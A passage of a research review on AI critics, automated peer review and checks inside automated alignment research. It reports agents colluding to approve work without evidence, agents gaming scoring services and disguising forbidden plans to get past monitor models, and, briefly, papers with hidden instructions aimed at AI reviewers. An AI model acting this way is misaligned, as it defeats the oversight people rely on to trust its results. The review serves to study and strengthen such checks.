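The calculation suggests that better models should face more pressure to collude, because their peers are right more often. The results fit this only loosely. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and both of its agents accepted without the log in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved only 83.5% but colluded slightly more often, in 85% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%. Models evidently differ in how readily they break a rule for a reward.

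### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, answer correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, answer wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns one point more than accepting, however reliable the peer is, so the penalties don't need adjusting as the generator improves. A correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy. A program compares the messages with the original log to decide whether it arrived, so the agents can't earn the reward by claiming to have seen it.

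The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in 192 games of six episodes each. They rewarded each message and private note according to the verdicts it could affect, and they also rewarded the agents for solving their own tasks. Without the task reward, task success a third of the way through training was 81%, compared with 87% for the full method.

During the games, the agents still saw the original scores and feedback. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Among individual verdicts, approvals without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. The agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before.

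The trained agents were told 164 times in these games that a rejection was wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, because the trained agents rejected more often. The trained agents still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but after such a note they accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Training therefore changed how the agents responded to misleading feedback.

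The habit also held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. When a trained agent played with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent accepted about as often as before. So a developer who controls only the critic could still benefit from this kind of training.

An agent can follow the rule without finding flaws, however. The share of wrong answers that agents rejected rose from 25% to 70% over all games, including some where the full log could be sent. Most of that improvement came from games where the log could not be sent, in which a trained agent rejects nearly everything. In the other games, the reported totals imply that verdicts accepting a wrong answer fell only from about 9% to 7.5% of all verdicts.

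The method also works only when a program can recognise the required evidence. A program can confirm that a critic received the training data before it approved a claim about leaks, but not that the critic had good enough reasons to think an honesty test measures honesty. Luo and colleagues say the method doesn't cover rules like this, where assessing the evidence takes judgement. They trained and tested in a single game, so it is unknown whether an agent that learns to respect one rule will respect others.

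### What ends collusion once it has formed

A developer may discover the problem only after a critic has approved unchecked work for weeks. Cahyono tested what helps at that point, using a shorter version of the game with only code tasks. He saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, each after both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. He then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

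| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each blind approval costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
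| Both memories wiped, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards didn't collude, so the rewards started the collusion. But ending the rewards often changed little. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its reasoning that rewards had ended and that it should still follow the protocol, then accepted without the log.

Under the unexplained penalty, if peers were again right 87% of the time, a blind approval would lose 1.3 points on average and a rejection would gain 1.3. Rejecting had become the better choice, yet most pairs kept approving. The agents were relying on their memory of what was acceptable rather than recalculating the best move in each episode.

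Agents kept approving even though the rule forbade it, and simple repetition doesn't explain why. When Cahyono took agents that had mostly rejected so far and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary, almost all of them accepted immediately. If repetition were the cause, we would expect them to have kept rejecting.

Replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped mutual approval only while there were no rewards. The newcomer then followed the rule, but the agent that stayed still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When rewards continued, the newcomer learned to approve as well. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent colluded, compared with 4 of 15 pairs with two fresh agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs where the newcomer was a different model.

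Wiping both memories ended the collusion as long as the rewards had also stopped. When rewards continued, fresh DeepSeek pairs were soon colluding in 79% of episodes. Deleting only part of the memory was unreliable. Deleting just the past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding and cut Gemini's rate to 45%, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. Deleting just the private notes made little difference for any model, even though such notes had usually preceded the first blind approval.

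Making the evidence available worked best against collusion. Cahyono told colluding agents that the complete logs could now be sent, and gave one agent in each pair faulty work to submit. Its partner accepted it in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted the faulty work.

This result suggests that the agents colluded because they had learned to judge work without evidence, rather than because they meant to protect their partners. An agent that meant to protect its partner would have had a reason to pass the faulty work even with the log available, but these agents rejected it as soon as they could see the log.

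Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so these rates may be too high for pairs that take longer to collude. The agents also kept a full transcript of their past, and critics that store only summaries might behave differently.

### Evidence on deliberate coordination

Studies of deliberate coordination usually instruct the agents to collude, so they provide little evidence of how often critics would choose to. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such instructions also distort tests of collusion detectors. Some detectors that read a model's internal activations had separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But in those tests all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been told to collude, so a detector could succeed by recognising the instruction.

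The researchers added agents that received the instruction and refused it. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen refuser, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One published detector scored 0.46. Their own best detector scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

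A detector can sometimes identify an agent's decision to collude. When agents all received the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude, a detector trained on their choices scored 0.73. With false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of collusion attempts. Reading the agents' messages wasn't a good substitute, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the group's preferred option before the vote.

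Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model Organisms of Collusion*, trained monitors to collude and found that correcting one kind of collusion reduced the other kinds without eliminating them. There has also been at least one real incident. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating worked together against the system that was supposed to check them. These cases show that models can coordinate against a check, but not how often critics trained to find flaws do so.

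### Paying and briefing a critic

The peer-checking game is artificial in ways that make approval unusually tempting. An agent can't both obey the rule and earn a good score. Because the work is usually correct, Cahyono grants that accepting a sensible summary is a reasonable response to a rule nobody can follow. Each episode also ends with accurate feedback on whether the answer was right. Alignment researchers can't give equally accurate feedback on a claim about honesty in deployment, so a critic that learned from their feedback might learn to approve whatever they already believe.

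Other parts of the game are closer to real practice. Auditors often have to work without logs. If a critic delays a sound paper, the team that wrote it will complain, but if the critic passes a flawed one, the flaw may go unnoticed. Over time, this feedback could favour approval, as the game's scores do.

One improvement would be to let a critic answer "not checked", so that it doesn't have to choose between approving work and calling it wrong. But this option alone doesn't remove the incentive to approve work without checking it. If "not checked" scored 0, a correct approval +1 and a wrong approval −1, a critic that approved everything from a generator that is right 87% of the time would still average 0.74. The scoring also has to penalize approval without the required evidence, even when the work turns out to be sound.

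Developers could also reward critics only for flaws that someone confirms. If a critic gains 1 point for a confirmed flaw and loses *c* points for a false alarm, it benefits on average from reporting any objection whose estimated probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, it reports objections that are more likely right than wrong. With *c* = 0.25, it reports anything with more than a 20% chance of being right, which may suit safety research better. The critic gets no points for approving work, so it can't gain by trusting a generator with a good record. However, it would also get few points for reviewing good work, and developers would probably need to plant errors to keep it practised.

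The critic's instructions should ask only for evidence the critic can get, and the developer should supply that evidence before asking for a verdict. A separate program should record what evidence the critic received. If a requirement is impossible to meet, the critic may learn that it doesn't have to follow its instructions strictly, and Cahyono's results suggest that it can keep acting this way after the impossible requirement is gone.

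It also seems safer to start the critic fresh for each paper, without a record of its past verdicts and how people received them. A critic with a memory might learn which mistakes a generator tends to repeat, but a researcher could list those mistakes in the brief instead.

Developers can test for these problems separately. If they withhold the data behind some papers and the critic approves them anyway, it has probably learned to approve without evidence. If it misses a planted flaw despite having access to all the files, it may have a blind spot. They can then plant the same flaw in an unrelated model's work. A critic that catches the flaw there but repeatedly passes it in the generator's work is favouring the generator, though possibly only because it rates text like its own more highly. A critic that coordinates deliberately could still pass these tests if it recognises them.

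## Field trials of AI review at conferences and journals

Conferences have used AI review on tens of thousands of submissions. These trials show how people treat an AI review when their own paper or decision is at stake. But nobody has a full list of the flaws in those submissions, so the organisers mostly measured what people thought of the feedback and whether they changed anything in response.

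### What readers thought

In the largest trial, at AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues ran the staged review system they also tested on altered papers. In autumn 2025, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer. GPT-5 wrote all the reviews in under 24 hours, for less than $1 per paper.

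Authors and committee members could then rate individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about them, on a scale from −2 to +2. The survey drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Better rated | Difference in average rating |
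|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

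These averages combine ratings from authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though neither group preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group and found a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors than among committee members, so the mix of respondents can't explain the whole difference. But authors may have rated the AI review more generously because, unlike the human reviewers, it could not recommend rejecting their paper.

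The respondents also chose to take part, and at most 9% of the AI reviews received any rating. Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would struggle to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

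The 13.8% figure doesn't show how often the AI reviews improved a judgement. A committee member might have changed her mind because of a real flaw or because of a false alarm. Others might have been influenced without noticing. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and significance. They also complained about nitpicking and excessive length. The researchers ran 1,356 citations from 100 AI reviews through a detector of invented references and inspected the ten it didn't accept. They found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. The check didn't cover whether the cited papers supported the reviewer's point.

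### What people changed

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 of an AI system that commented on human reviews rather than on the papers. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and cost about 50 cents per review. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it could send them private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it to improve a reviewer's existing points, not to add new ones, so it was unlikely to increase the number of flaws that reviewers found.

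The researchers assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback, and 18,946 got it. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because most of the assigned reviews that got no feedback were already well written, and the control group still includes such reviews. But even if none of the reviewers who got no feedback revised anything, 22.4% of the whole assigned group did, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

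Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result does not cover the 73% of recipients who left their reviews unchanged. The study also did not compare these revisions with ones that reviewers made without AI feedback. Length may have affected the preference too, since revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that length easily sways people who judge a review's quality.

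One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system pointed out that a table in the paper seemed to answer this, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The researchers give this as an example of a reviewer adopting a suggestion. The new question may be better, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the paper.

The feedback had little effect on later stages. Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were 6% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in that group and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

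Software developers also revise their work in response to AI review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI runs on every proposed change to its own code. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run programs. Developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

OpenAI prioritized precision over recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worthwhile if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves ten hours, the threshold drops to about 2.5%. A reviewer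 tuned for everyday code may therefore leave out doubtful flaws that would be well worth checking in safety research.

The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the two may share blind spots. Developers acted on 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues think the similar rates suggest that the reviewer works about equally well on both kinds of code.

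But a shared blind spot would mainly reduce the number of real bugs the reviewer reports, and might hardly change the share of comments that people act on. Suppose human code and Codex code each contain 100 bugs, and the reviewer finds 60 in the human code but only 30 in Codex's. Developers could still act on half of the comments in both cases, even though the reviewer missed 70 of Codex's bugs and only 40 of the human ones.

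OpenAI also measured recall on known bugs, and it was consistently higher for human-written code than for code written by Codex. An earlier AI reviewer had found these bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out bugs that AI reviewers tend to miss.

### Errors that authors confirmed

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors feedback before they submit a paper. Authors know their own work well, so they can often tell whether a reported error is real. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain that the tool divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones. It then combines the findings, using web searches to catch claims about papers or theorems that don't exist.

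The Paper Assistant Tool had its first trial at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (2025) that authors opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers. In a survey with 124 responses, 11.6% said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One team had missed a simple bug for months and had to change or add seven or eight pages.

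ICML 2026 then offered the tool for a wider range of papers. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues found that 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory reported such a gap. Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of the feedback.

These figures are closer to a count of errors caught than any from AAAI or ICLR, but authors whose papers had a serious error may have been more likely to respond. The ICML survey received 869 responses for about 4,500 papers. If theory authors responded at the same rate as everyone else, and no paper without a response had a serious gap, the tool found one in only about 7% of theory papers. The true share is probably between 7% and 35%.

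The tool also raised false alarms, including claims that correct proofs were wrong. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual, yet 97% and 92%, respectively, said they would use it again. An expert can value such a tool if one useful warning makes up for the time spent rejecting false ones, but a reader who can't tell useful warnings from false ones would benefit less.

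Google's two accounts also differ on how helpful ICML authors found the tool. In the retrospective, 73.3% of 869 respondents (about 637 people) called it very or mostly helpful. In the later paper, the figure is 90.7% of 733 respondents (about 665). The second group contains more satisfied people, so it can't simply be a subset of the first, and Google must have counted responses differently in the two accounts.

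Neither survey could measure what the tool missed. Jayaram and colleagues tested a version of the tool that used a newer model on 29 known mathematical errors from retracted or corrected papers. It caught 26, while a single request to the same model caught 16. They also warn that feedback before submission may remove a paper's more obvious problems and make it look stronger than it is. Human reviewers would then see fewer signs that the paper needs a closer look.

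### Whether AI and human reviewers agree

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, asked for papers with AI systems as first authors and used AI systems as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose the 48 papers they accepted.

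The AI reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. This measures agreement between scores, not the error correlation discussed earlier. Three perfect reviewers would agree completely because they would all recognise the same good papers, but reviewers might also agree because they all liked the same superficial features. Without a separate measure of quality, nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from shared errors.

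| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from human score, top 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini gave much higher scores than GPT-5 and Claude. A paper could reach the human experts with a 3 from both of those models if Gemini gave it a 6. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the positive results. A developer who combines scores from several models should first adjust for how high each model tends to score.

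GPT-5 and Claude came fairly close to the human scores. But the organisers had adjusted the reviewers' instructions to match human scores on older ICLR papers, so some of this agreement comes from that adjustment. Humans reviewed only papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so the trial can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected, or whether they would have agreed with people about the other 174 papers.

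More specific checks gave clearer results. An automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions. Another program looked for hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, which the conference rejected. The program would have missed any instructions hidden in ways it didn't recognise.

### The flaws that nobody reports

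A satisfaction survey can show whether people are likely to keep using a tool, and a revision rate can show whether they act on its advice. Neither measures recall, the share of real flaws the tool finds, because people can't complain about or fix a flaw they don't know about.

Suppose two AI reviewers each read 100 papers, and every paper has one serious flaw. The first finds 80 of the flaws and the second finds 20. Both also give every author good advice about wording. All the authors are pleased and revise their papers, so the reviewers get the same satisfaction and revision rates. But 20 papers still have a serious flaw after the first reviewer's feedback, and 80 do after the second's.

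Satisfaction and revision rates can also rise when a reviewer gets worse. A convincing false alarm may lead an author to run an unnecessary experiment, which counts as a revision. If developers train the reviewer to produce comments that people act on, they may reward persuasion, as happened with the answers in the experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Newer models will find more flaws than the models in these trials did, but neither measure will show how many they miss.

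A conference could learn more by giving AI reviews to a random half of its papers and counting later corrections and failed replications in both halves. Such a trial would need many papers and several years, and it would miss errors that nobody discovers. Feedback comes faster in software, where Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI has seen fewer approved changes that later need a bug fix. They give no figures, and other improvements over the same period could have contributed.

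Authors could also volunteer a second copy of their paper, containing a planted error, that only the AI reviewer would see. This would measure what share of planted errors the AI reviewer catches in current submissions, without wasting human reviewers' time.

### When reviewers should see the AI report

A reviewer who reads an AI report before forming her own opinion may *anchor* on it, meaning that her judgement stays too close to the report. She might accept its false alarms, or stop looking for other flaws once she has checked the ones it lists. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT seldom added comments of their own, which suggests that the second problem is common.

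Suppose an AI reviewer finds 60% of a paper's flaws and a person working alone finds 30%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 72%. If the person only checks the AI reviewer's list, the two find at most 60%.

The Alignment journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they submit their own. This could waste some of their time, because the AI report may raise a problem they would have wanted to address from the start. But it would give the journal separate human and AI lists of flaws for each paper, so editors could count how many confirmed flaws the AI report adds. That count is more informative than asking reviewers whether they liked the report.

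The plan can't fully prevent anchoring, however, because the journal won't try to stop reviewers from using AI themselves. A reviewer may have read a chatbot's critique before writing the first report. If the journal's AI report comes from a similar model, the two lists will overlap more than they would if the reviewer had worked without AI. Editors would need to know how each reviewer used AI before treating the lists as independent.

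The journal also wants to use AI before papers reach reviewers, to find significant errors that an editor can check. At first, the system would only report these errors to the editor. If it proves accurate, the journal might automatically return a flagged paper to its authors, who could resubmit it after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems. False alarms would then do more harm, since authors would have to deal with them before anyone at the journal had looked at the paper.

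Reviewers at BOSC 2026, a conference on open-source bioinformatics software, also preferred to use AI for checkable tasks. According to *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026), they appreciated AI help with checking software licences and whether programs would run, but were wary of handing over subjective judgements, such as whether a submission was relevant to the conference.

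Much of the work of the Alignment Journal's editors will involve subjective judgement. By September 2026, the journal had appointed eight senior editors and was inviting selected authors to submit. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its papers must be correct, provide insight into intelligent systems, and be especially valuable reading for at least some alignment researchers. The journal is looking for claims that would still matter without any particular model or benchmark, such as an impossibility theorem or a precise conceptual argument.

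AI reviewers may be able to help check correctness, especially in proofs. But the most common complaint about them at AAAI was about their judgement of novelty and significance, which is closer to the journal's other two criteria. The journal will also usually reject benchmark papers, and evaluations that don't advance theory, so other venues will have to check much of the empirical work that AI agents can produce in large quantities.

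### A fully automated journal

*Mirror*, a journal from the Machine Institute, covers interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It describes itself as fully automated. According to The Living Library's *Mirror* entry, language models do all the research and write all the papers. The journal welcomes minor and confirmatory findings because AI systems can read far more than people can. It also intends its papers to become training data for future AI systems that do safety research.

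Publishing confirmations is useful if they are independent, but papers written by similar AI models may share a mistaken assumption. An AI system that only counts papers would not account for this.

Using the papers as training data could also make errors harder to catch later. Suppose a paper wrongly concludes that a certain internal signal shows whether a model is lying. If a future generator and critic are both trained on that paper, the generator may rely on the signal and the critic may accept it.

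Even a fairly good automated check could let many such papers through. With the generator and critic from the earlier example and an error correlation of 0.39, about one in seven papers a journal published would be flawed, even if the journal never rejected a sound one. Rerunning each paper's experiments on new data before adding the paper to a training set would catch some of these errors.

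## AI checkers inside automated alignment research

Anthropic has published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research and people then had to decide which results to believe. Nobody planted errors in the agents' work, so neither study can measure a checker's recall. Both are still useful because the agents were working to raise a score, and some tried to do so dishonestly.

### Nine agents and one score

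The first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), was about weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a shared forum and a remote service that scored their results. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it matches the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the model trained on correct labels 80%, a score of 0.5 would mean the strong model was right 70% of the time.

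Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task about which chat responses people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The agents never had the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to the scoring service as often as they liked. They found several ways to score well without better training. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also trained many versions of a model and kept the one that scored highest by luck, or used the scoring service's replies to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new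 tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Any trick they missed would still be in the results.

The usual defence against shortcuts is to test on data from another source. This failed here for maths and coding, where methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the second set of questions. If the most common answer is usually right in both sets, a method that picks it will pass both tests. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search only on the chat task, where they had found fewer such patterns, and used maths and coding to try out finished methods.

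The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the best human-tuned method on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that they list elsewhere with a score of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the method that scored 0.97 has had no production trial, and the failure is little evidence about it.

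Wen and colleagues also report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that checking is easier than producing, at least for research that can be scored. But Wen and colleagues had not foreseen how the agents would game the score, and they expect the methods to become harder to verify if agents learn only from outcomes.

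### Five layers of checking

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger project with more built-in checks. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten bad habits out of small open models, including deception, flattery and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each habit, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the trained model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again. The agents proposed a total of 1,601 methods. Depending on the habit, the best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

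The researchers combined the gains on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gains nothing from a trick that works on only one benchmark.

| Layer | Who or what decides | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
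| Frozen paper | A program that prevents later changes | A record for other checks to use |
| Code approval | Two monitor models | Opinion |
| Isolated held-out test | Scores on data the agents never saw | Measurement, though a model grades some answers |
| Behavioural audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as auditor and judge | Recorded behaviour with an opinion about it |
| Scan for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5, then Opus 4.8 | Opinion |

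### The frozen paper

Before training, each agent writes a short paper with the method, the reasons for expecting it to work, the data and the settings, but no results. The system freezes the text and later attaches it to the score, so the agent can't change its account of what it was testing after seeing the result.

Freezing the paper does not correct for luck, however. Suppose that 150 methods for one habit are all equally good, and that chance typically moves each score by 3 points. The best of the 150 would then score about 8 points above the average, with nothing misreported in its paper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the agents with 28 human researchers, whose best ideas scored lower on all seven habits they worked on. The researchers also could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The leaderboard does record every attempt, so readers can count them.

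### Approval by the same model

An agent can train its method only after a monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, has reviewed the code. The monitor checks for three violations: training examples that come from the agent or another leading model, any use of benchmark data, and data generated by a larger model. A second monitor compares the code with the frozen paper. It rejects the method if the two differ materially or the paper leaves out something needed to repeat the run. Approval covers only that exact code, and the scoring program rejects anything else.

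A program enforces the verdict, but the verdict is still a model's judgement. This hardly matters for some violations, such as loading a benchmark file, because whether the code does so is close to a yes-or-no question that a monitor can answer even if it reasons just like the agent. It matters more when the monitor must judge whether a set of training examples imitates a benchmark too closely, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent may accept the same argument the agent did.

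The later scan found 10 cases in which an agent created data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and 8 in which it disguised a forbidden plan. The scan counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, so these counts don't measure how often the monitors approved something they should have rejected.

Retries weaken this check. If the monitor catches a disguised violation 80% of the time and its verdicts on each attempt are independent, an agent that rewords its plan after each rejection has a 59% chance of approval within four tries. A developer could keep the rejected versions and look harder at any method that needed several attempts.

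The monitors have one advantage over the agents in the peer-checking game, who had to judge work without its log. The monitors can see the code, so they can reach the right verdict by checking it rather than by approving blindly.

### The isolated test

The held-out data sits in a separate user account, and the operating system lets only the scoring program read it. An agent submits a trained model and gets back total scores. For all ten habits, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is better evidence than a monitor's approval because, even if the monitors missed something, the agents could not see the questions.

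The strength of the held-out test varied by benchmark. For unsupported claims, the test was a different dataset about checking summaries. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from the same collection of text adventures the agents were optimising for. A shortcut that worked in the original games could therefore also work in the test, as happened with the maths problems in April. The researchers reduced this risk by having agents optimise for several benchmarks at once. When agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't generalise.

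A measurement can also be too imprecise to detect a problem. To check whether a method had damaged the model's other abilities, the researchers tested its general knowledge, maths and instruction-following. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score can drop by about 11 to 13 points before the method is rejected. All ten winning methods passed, although the instruction-following score fell with each of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

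Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten in the same direction across the winning methods probably aren't, even though some of the methods share a target model and therefore a baseline. Chen and colleagues report the drops in an appendix and say that the check only rules out a collapse. But in the abstract of the PDF version, they write that the agents' methods work "while preserving general capability", and a critic that read only the abstract would have no reason to doubt that claim.

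### The behavioural audit

The researchers then audited the trained models with Petri. The agents in the main experiment had not optimised for Petri, and the researchers had not used it to choose between methods. This made it a more independent test than the held-out benchmark, which the researchers had used to pick which of the leading methods to audit. In conversations of one, three and five turns, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every habit.

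Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the conversations and also scored them, so the judge came from the same family as the agents that had designed the training. Equal leniency towards both versions of the small model would not bias the comparison between them. But the comparison would be unfair if training had taught the model to write in a style that Claude models score highly. The ban on training examples written by the agents makes this less likely. Having another company's model score a sample of the transcripts would test for it.

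In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to raise the Petri audit score itself. It worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

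The researchers rejected solutions that made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which rules out two known ways of improving the score without improving the behaviour. But the agents were optimising for Petri, so that result lacks the separate audit that Petri provided in the main experiment. A developer who wants to use agents this way needs a second audit that the agents never optimise for.

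### The scan for cheating

After each run, another check scans the full record of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. The records are too long for a model to read at once, so the check splits them into pieces. Sonnet 5 summarises each piece and rates it for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any piece is rated 4 or more, Opus 4.8 reads the whole record and decides whether the agent cheated.

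The second reading is meant to remove false alarms, which build up quickly when one piece is enough to flag a record. If a record has 40 pieces and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the first reading will flag about a third of honest records. But the second reading can't catch cheating that the first one missed. If each reading catches 80% of the cheating that reaches it, the whole scan catches 64%.

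The scan confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. The rest mostly involved the imitation benchmarks and disguised plans, and some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none is among the methods the study reports.

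### Why 2.4% is not a rate of cheating

The 39 cases are only the cheating that the scan caught, so estimating how often the agents cheated would require knowing the scan's recall. The table is based on the assumption that all 39 are real.

| Recall of the scan | Methods that involved cheating | Share of all 1,601 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 49 | 3.0% |
| 50% | 78 | 4.9% |
| 20% | 195 | 12.2% |

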